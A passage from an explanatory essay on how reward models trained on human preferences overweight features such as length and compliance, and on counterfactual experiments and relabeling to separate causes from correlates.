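
These reward models could be defended on the grounds that length and compliance are often good. People usually ask a question because they want an answer, and a longer answer may explain more. Liu and colleagues partly accept this defense, and do not treat a long or well-formatted response as a problem if the reward model still prefers it after they neutralize its length and formatting.

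The data alone cannot show whether people choose an answer because of its length or because of something that comes with length. The same is true of the features Movva and colleagues found. For example, Community Alignment users may dislike sustainable options, or they may dislike hearing about sustainability when they asked about something else. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features cause people's choices, but a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it does.

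An experiment can separate a cause of people's preferences from a correlate by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same. To test length, a researcher could write a short and a long answer containing the same information and ask people to choose between them. If people prefer the long answer, length itself affects their choice. If they do not, length probably predicted their earlier choices because longer answers tended to contain more information.

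The researcher can then give the same pairs to the reward model. Suppose people pick the long version 52% of the time, but the reward model scores it 1 point higher, which implies that people would pick it 73% of the time. The reward model has then learned to give length far more weight than people do. The result may differ between requests for a one-word answer and requests for an explanation, so the test should include both.

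*RATE* (2025) runs the reward model's half of this experiment by having a language model rewrite responses to change a single attribute, such as sentiment or complexity. The rewrites are imperfect because a language model asked to make an answer more cheerful may also correct its spelling. Comparing two rewrites could reduce this problem, since both would have the corrected spelling.

Even when a feature causes people's choices, a developer may be wrong to reward it. LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content, and they may well prefer compliance for its own sake. Movva and colleagues changed the labels on the harmful examples, which improved the resulting reward model's safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing its general performance. The new labels contradict the users' choices, so a reward model that follows them is worse at predicting those users'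 judgments on the harmful examples.
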